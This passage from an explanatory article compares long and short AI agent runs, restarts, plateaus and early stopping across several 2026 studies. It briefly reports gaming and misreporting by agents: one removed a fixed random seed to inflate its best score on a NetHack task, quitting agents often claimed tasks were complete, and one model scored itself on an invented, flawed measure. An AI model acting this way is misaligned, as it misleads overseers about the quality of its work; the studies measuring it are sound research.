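Here m is the time at which a model reaches half its ceiling, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. Zhu and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest with a typical error of less than a point. Single runs look quite different, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs like those in GLM-5.1's database run, so the smooth curve can't predict whether a particular stalled run will improve with more time.

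GLM-5.1's small context window probably lowered its score. On 42 of the tasks, the researchers compared Opus 4.8's scores with a million-token window and with a 200,000-token window. The larger window raised the score by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve. Because the gap didn't widen, the result suggests that a small window doesn't mainly hurt performance in the later hours.

### Late gains in day-long runs

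A newer study, *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), gave agents built on six models up to 24 hours to speed up or improve the software that trains and runs AI models. Its 25 tasks come in three sizes: operators (single calculations or data transfers), modules (components of a larger program) and systems (complete workflows, such as a whole training process). Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 150 runs.

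In 135 of the runs, the best score was still rising in the second half. Most of these late gains were small. Among runs that already had a score at halfway, the median later improvement was 3.05 per cent, though 33 runs improved by more than 10 per cent.

| Type of task | Time limit | Runs at 90% of their final score by halfway | Median time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 12 hours | 78.8% | About 3 hours |
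| Module | 24 hours | 93.3% | About 2.8 hours |
| System | 24 hours | 64.2% | About 9.8 hours |

The figures exclude runs that never got a valid score. They also measure each run against its own final score, so an agent that gets stuck in the first hour reaches 90 per cent very early. Even so, a typical module run gained little after three hours, whereas more than a third of the system runs were still below 90 per cent of their final score at halfway.

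Some runs improved after a long plateau. In 51 of the 150 runs, the agent set a new best after going at least a quarter of its time limit without one, and in 29 of those the improvement was larger than 1 per cent. On one task, Qwen 3.8 Flash stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours and then reached 8.58.

The only GLM model in the study was GLM-5.3-Flash, which came last overall. On one kernel task it took 1,715 actions (tool calls or pieces of text), about the same as the 1,700 steps Lou advertised for GLM-5.1. Qwen took 884 actions on the same task and produced a kernel that ran two and a half times as fast.

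### Why restarts are the right control

A longer run gives an agent more chances to get lucky, so a better result after eight hours doesn't prove that the agent learned anything during the run. For example, the best of four dice rolls averages 5.2, compared with 3.5 for a single roll, even though earlier rolls have no effect on later ones.

Suppose a fresh two-hour attempt at the address script has a 20 per cent chance of hitting on the hash table. Four separate attempts take eight hours in total, and the chance that at least one of them finds it is

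1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

Suppose the agent instead works for eight hours without a restart, over many runs. If it finds the hash table in 59 per cent of them, the last six hours have helped only as much as three more independent two-hour attempts would. If it succeeds in 85 per cent, its notes and tests from the early hours are helping. If it succeeds in only 35 per cent, it is sticking to its first approach, and the programmer would do better to restart it every two hours. A company could give the same impressive demonstration in all three cases, because it needs only one successful run.

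Luck can inflate a best score. While building a task based on the game NetHack, Zhu and colleagues noticed that an agent had removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Across 311 submissions, the agent's best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. The researchers revised or dropped tasks with faults like this.

They then ran the control with Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous twelve-hour run averaged 43.0 points, and the best of six two-hour attempts averaged 36.1, so building on earlier work added almost seven points beyond the benefit of having several chances. They did not run this control with GLM-5.1, so part of its rise from 26.0 to 37.4 may come from having more chances.

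### One long run or several short ones

Hu and colleagues made the same comparison with two newer models on six tasks. They gave each model one full-length run, two half-length runs and four quarter-length runs, with the same total GPU time for each setup. GPT-6 Astra did best with the full-length run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with shorter runs on three, including both operator tasks.

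Long runs did better relative to short ones as the tasks got larger. On average, the best of four short runs reached 102.6 per cent of the long run's score on operators, 96.9 per cent on modules and 77.3 per cent on systems. A complete training process has to work end to end before anyone can make it faster, and a six-hour run may spend much of its time getting that far. On one module task, both models' long runs were behind the best half-length run after twelve hours but overtook it within the next two hours.

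Each model had only one long run per task, so a lucky or unlucky run could decide a comparison. Astra's six out of six would be unlikely if run length made no difference, but Claude's three out of six could easily be two or four if the runs were repeated.

Other studies have found cases where short runs do better. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that on one machine-learning task, agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The second six hours would have had to add about 3.4 points to justify the extra cost. The best of several six-hour agents did better for the same cost, and a team of two agents trying different approaches did better still. In *SEAR* (2026), where agents write programs that control robots, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher with the best of three short attempts than with one session three times as long.

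| Study | Model and tasks | Long run | Short runs | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, 17 mixed tasks | 12 hours | Six of 2 hours | Long, 43.0 to 36.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, 6 AI software tasks | 12 or 24 hours | Two or four with the same total | Long on all 6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, the same 6 tasks | 12 or 24 hours | Two or four with the same total | Long on 3 |
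| *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* | One machine-learning task | 12 hours | 6 hours each, same total | Short |
| *SEAR* | GPT-5.6 Sol, robot control | Full session | Three of a third each | Short |

A long run seems to work better when each hour's work depends on the previous hour's, and restarting seems to work better when the result depends mostly on one good idea. Zhipu's kernel test is probably between these two cases. Hu and colleagues class the Level 3 problems in KernelBench as modules, and if GLM-5.1 behaves like their two models, four runs of 300 turns might have done nearly as well as one run of 1,200. The desktop looks more like a system task, at least if its programs share files and settings. If they don't, 50 short runs could each have built one application.

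These comparisons partly leave out two advantages of short runs. Short runs can be done in parallel, so four six-hour runs finish in six hours, and they can be cheaper because their histories stay short. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found, on one programming-contest problem, that an agent's cost grew almost as fast as the square of the number of queries. At that rate, a run of 400 queries would cost about as much as sixteen runs of 100. Caching and compaction reduce the difference, but runs with the same total hours can still differ in cost.

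Someone also has to pick the best of the short runs. In *SEAR*, the attempt that scored highest on the validation tests had often fitted them too closely. For Zhipu's desktop task, a person would have to try each version.

Mixing long and short runs may work better than using either alone. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) compared ways to divide 40 iterations among runs of different lengths. The best mix reached an average reward of 45.4, compared with 36.4 for 40 single-iteration runs.

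*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes a more elaborate scheme, tested on thirteen tasks. Four agents start from scratch, and the best one continues alone. After it has used a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, the harness starts several copies from its work, lets them explore for a while, and keeps only the best. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of stalled runs, reports that this scheme beat both single runs and the best of several runs on the same budget. As in evolutionary search, an outer program controls when to try something different.

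### Agents that stop too soon

Many agents stop before they reach a long plateau. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 36 optimisation tasks with limits of two to twelve hours and ran each model three times per task. Persistence in testing and editing predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt did. This doesn't prove that persistence causes success, since a capable model also has more ideas worth testing. GLM-5 averaged 0.43 on a scale of 0 to 1, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.36 but behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.68.

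Zheng and colleagues examined 665 runs on the same tasks by seven mostly newer models. In 66 per cent of them, the agent stopped on its own, typically after about a third of the available time. Agents tended to stop right after submitting work, whether or not it was an improvement, and the last submission was a new best in only 26 per cent of cases. Agents that quit claimed in 87 per cent of their final messages that the task was complete.

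GLM-5.2 was the most persistent of the seven models. It stopped itself in 38 per cent of its runs and typically used the whole time limit, whereas GPT-5.5 stopped itself in 97 per cent and typically used a fifth of the time. GLM-5.2 came second in points gained per run but sixth in points gained per hour, while GPT-5.5 came last per run and second per hour. The hourly figures favour models that quit early, because the first hours are the most productive. But GPT-5.5 was also among the top three in a comparison of all the models over the same early stretch.

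Zhipu therefore does seem to have made its models unusually persistent, which is an advantage when nobody is supervising them. A programmer can get some of the same benefit from a faster model with a simple change to the harness: starting a fresh run whenever the agent quits, and keeping the best result. Zheng and colleagues calculated that this would raise the average score by 4.4 points. On FrontierSWE, where they studied 724 runs with complete records, it would add 3.5 points. They estimated this from recorded runs, assuming that an agent behaves the same when it has less time left.

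Refusing to let the agent stop can also help. In one of the *Infrathon* runs, GLM-5.3-Flash declared a kernel finished, but the harness prompted it to continue, and it then made the kernel 25 per cent faster. Hu and colleagues selected this as one of three cases, so it doesn't show how often such gains occur.

Persistence can apparently come from training too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares the open model Qwen3.5-27B with TerminalHorizon-27B, a version trained on long command-line tasks. Both had twelve hours to combine three-dimensional measurements from several camera views into one scene. The original model invented its own quality measure, scored well on it and stopped after 12.1 minutes. That measure checked the result against a single view, so it missed surfaces visible only from other views. The trained model went on to revise both its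 method and its measure of progress, and scored 27 per cent higher on the hidden test.

This example supports Zhipu's idea that a model can learn to question its own approach. But it is a single task picked to illustrate the difference, and the training may have made the model better at programming in general. Restarting the original model would be an interesting control. It could have made 59 attempts of 12.1 minutes in the time available, but it might well have picked a bad one if it had chosen among them with the same faulty measure.

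A different harness can have a similar effect without any training. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes AiScientist, a harness that spends the early part of a run on understanding the task and planning. When tested with GLM-5 on a set of machine-learning competitions, AiScientist started more slowly than two other harnesses, AIDE and Codex, but kept improving after their early gains had largely levelled off. More time helped GLM-5 in this experiment when the harness used the time well, although Zhipu says that more time doesn't help the model.

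The effect of a harness also depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues compared their standard set-up with two alternatives on 14 of their tasks. In one, the agent writes down a goal and keeps it active until it has checked that the work is complete. In the other, called a Ralph loop, the harness repeatedly starts a fresh session that continues from a progress file. GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1 points with the standard set-up, 31.8 with the goal and 27.6 with the loop. GPT-5.5's average hardly changed, but its scores on individual tasks changed a lot. The loop raised its score on a pollution-tracing task from 38.5 to 62.2 and lowered its score on a compiler task from 72.4 to 52.6. A demonstration on one task could therefore make either harness look much better than it is.

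### What ends a plateau

Zheng and colleagues found that restarting a run after a certain time without progress usually makes results worse. Adding this rule to one that restarts agents when they quit lowered the average score by 4.6 points on the *AutoLab* tasks and by 11.5 points on FrontierSWE.

At 35 per cent of the time limit, two runs of GLM-5.2 on the same task had both gone about a tenth of the limit without a new best score. One was at 91 points and gained only 1.0 more, while the other was at 65 and gained another 22.7. A stopping rule based only on the length of the plateau would treat both runs alike and stop the one with more to gain.

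What matters is the expected gain:

expected gain = chance of a new best × average size of the improvement

A long plateau lowers the chance that the next improvement comes soon, but has no visible effect on how large that improvement is. Its size depends on how far the run's score is behind those of other runs. Suppose a stalled run that is far behind has a 5 per cent chance of gaining 20 points in the next half hour, while a run that improved recently has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 2. The expected gain is 1 point for the stalled run and 0.2 points for the other.

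To use this rule, people need to know what other runs have achieved, and for a new problem they generally don't. For the database task, they can now compare against GLM-5.1's result of 21,472 queries per second. If a second run on the same machine stalled at 8,000, its owner would have good reason to let it continue.

However, more attempts don't always help. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that play 12 competitive games, then ranked the programs against those from past student competitions. They tested GLM-5.3 in more depth than the other models. (Zhipu sponsored the study.) Each agent had a budget of 128 test matches and 16 evaluations against the full field. On four games with weak results, the researchers let GLM-5.3 continue to three times that budget.

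| Game | Rank with the normal budget | Rank with three times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Generals | 17 | 17 |
| LOTA | 22 | 22 |
| Miracle | 26 | 19 |
| AntWar2 | 9 | 6 |

Two of the four programs didn't improve, and none reached first place. The budget was set in matches and evaluations rather than hours, but the agent could revise its program any number of times between them.

In Miracle, new information helped GLM-5.3 more than extra attempts. In a separate run with the normal budget, it studied recordings of matches between other players instead of its own and reached rank 15, four places higher than with the tripled budget. The recordings presumably showed it strategies it had not thought of, while its own matches only showed what happened when it played its own way. Studying other players' matches does not always help, though. In another game, AntWar, the same change led to rank 19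 instead of 5.

More detailed feedback can have the same effect. In the gravitational-wave task from *EdgeBench*, GPT-5.5 was stuck at about 52 points after four hours of adjusting its signal processing. The hidden test scored each part of the answer separately, and the scores showed that the motion of the two black holes had the most room for improvement. GPT-5.5 concentrated on this for the next hour, raising that part's score from 64 to 89 and the total to almost 60. Over the whole run, only 27 of its 224 submissions produced a noticeable improvement. An agent that sees only an overall score has to find the weak part itself, as GLM-5.1 did by profiling in the database run.

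### What counts as a new strategy

When agents do escape a plateau, they usually do it with an existing method. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven leading models on 36 long research and engineering tasks and concluded that the models work more like "engineering optimizers" than fully autonomous researchers. The models' best solutions mostly adapted or combined established techniques, and truly new methods were rare.

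This doesn't contradict Zhipu's claim if "new strategy" means new to the run, as clusters were in the database run. But the term needs some further requirement, or every edit would count as a change of strategy. A reasonable test is whether the new version differs from the old one only in its numbers. If so, the agent has only tuned its method.

Known techniques can still produce new results. In *Infrathon*, Claude Opus 5.5 had to compress the data that a video model keeps in memory. A method designed by human researchers made the data 6.8 times smaller on average. Claude's final version made it almost 20 times smaller, with better picture quality. Its main techniques were all standard, including principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and entropy coding, which gives common values shorter codes.

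Hu and colleagues recorded what changed at five points in the run, with a score that combines compression and quality:

| Submission | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | Simple compression to four bits per number | 5.80 |
| 7th | Principal component analysis and entropy coding | 14.07 |
| 8th | Coarser rounding, chosen by testing | 17.66 |
| 16th | A method that rounds many numbers jointly | 21.90 |
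| 22nd | Compressed side information, shared clusters and finer rounding where needed | 28.45 |

The largest jump came from a structural change, as Zhipu would predict. But the eighth submission raised the score by 26 per cent just by adjusting the rounding, while the sixteenth, which introduced a new rounding method, scored 24 per cent higher than the eighth. Counting structural changes, as Zhipu does, therefore misses much of what makes a long run productive.

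A model may not find such changes in every run. Li and colleagues report that results varied substantially between runs of the same model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GLM-5 averaged 0.43, or 0.55 counting only the best of its three runs on each task.
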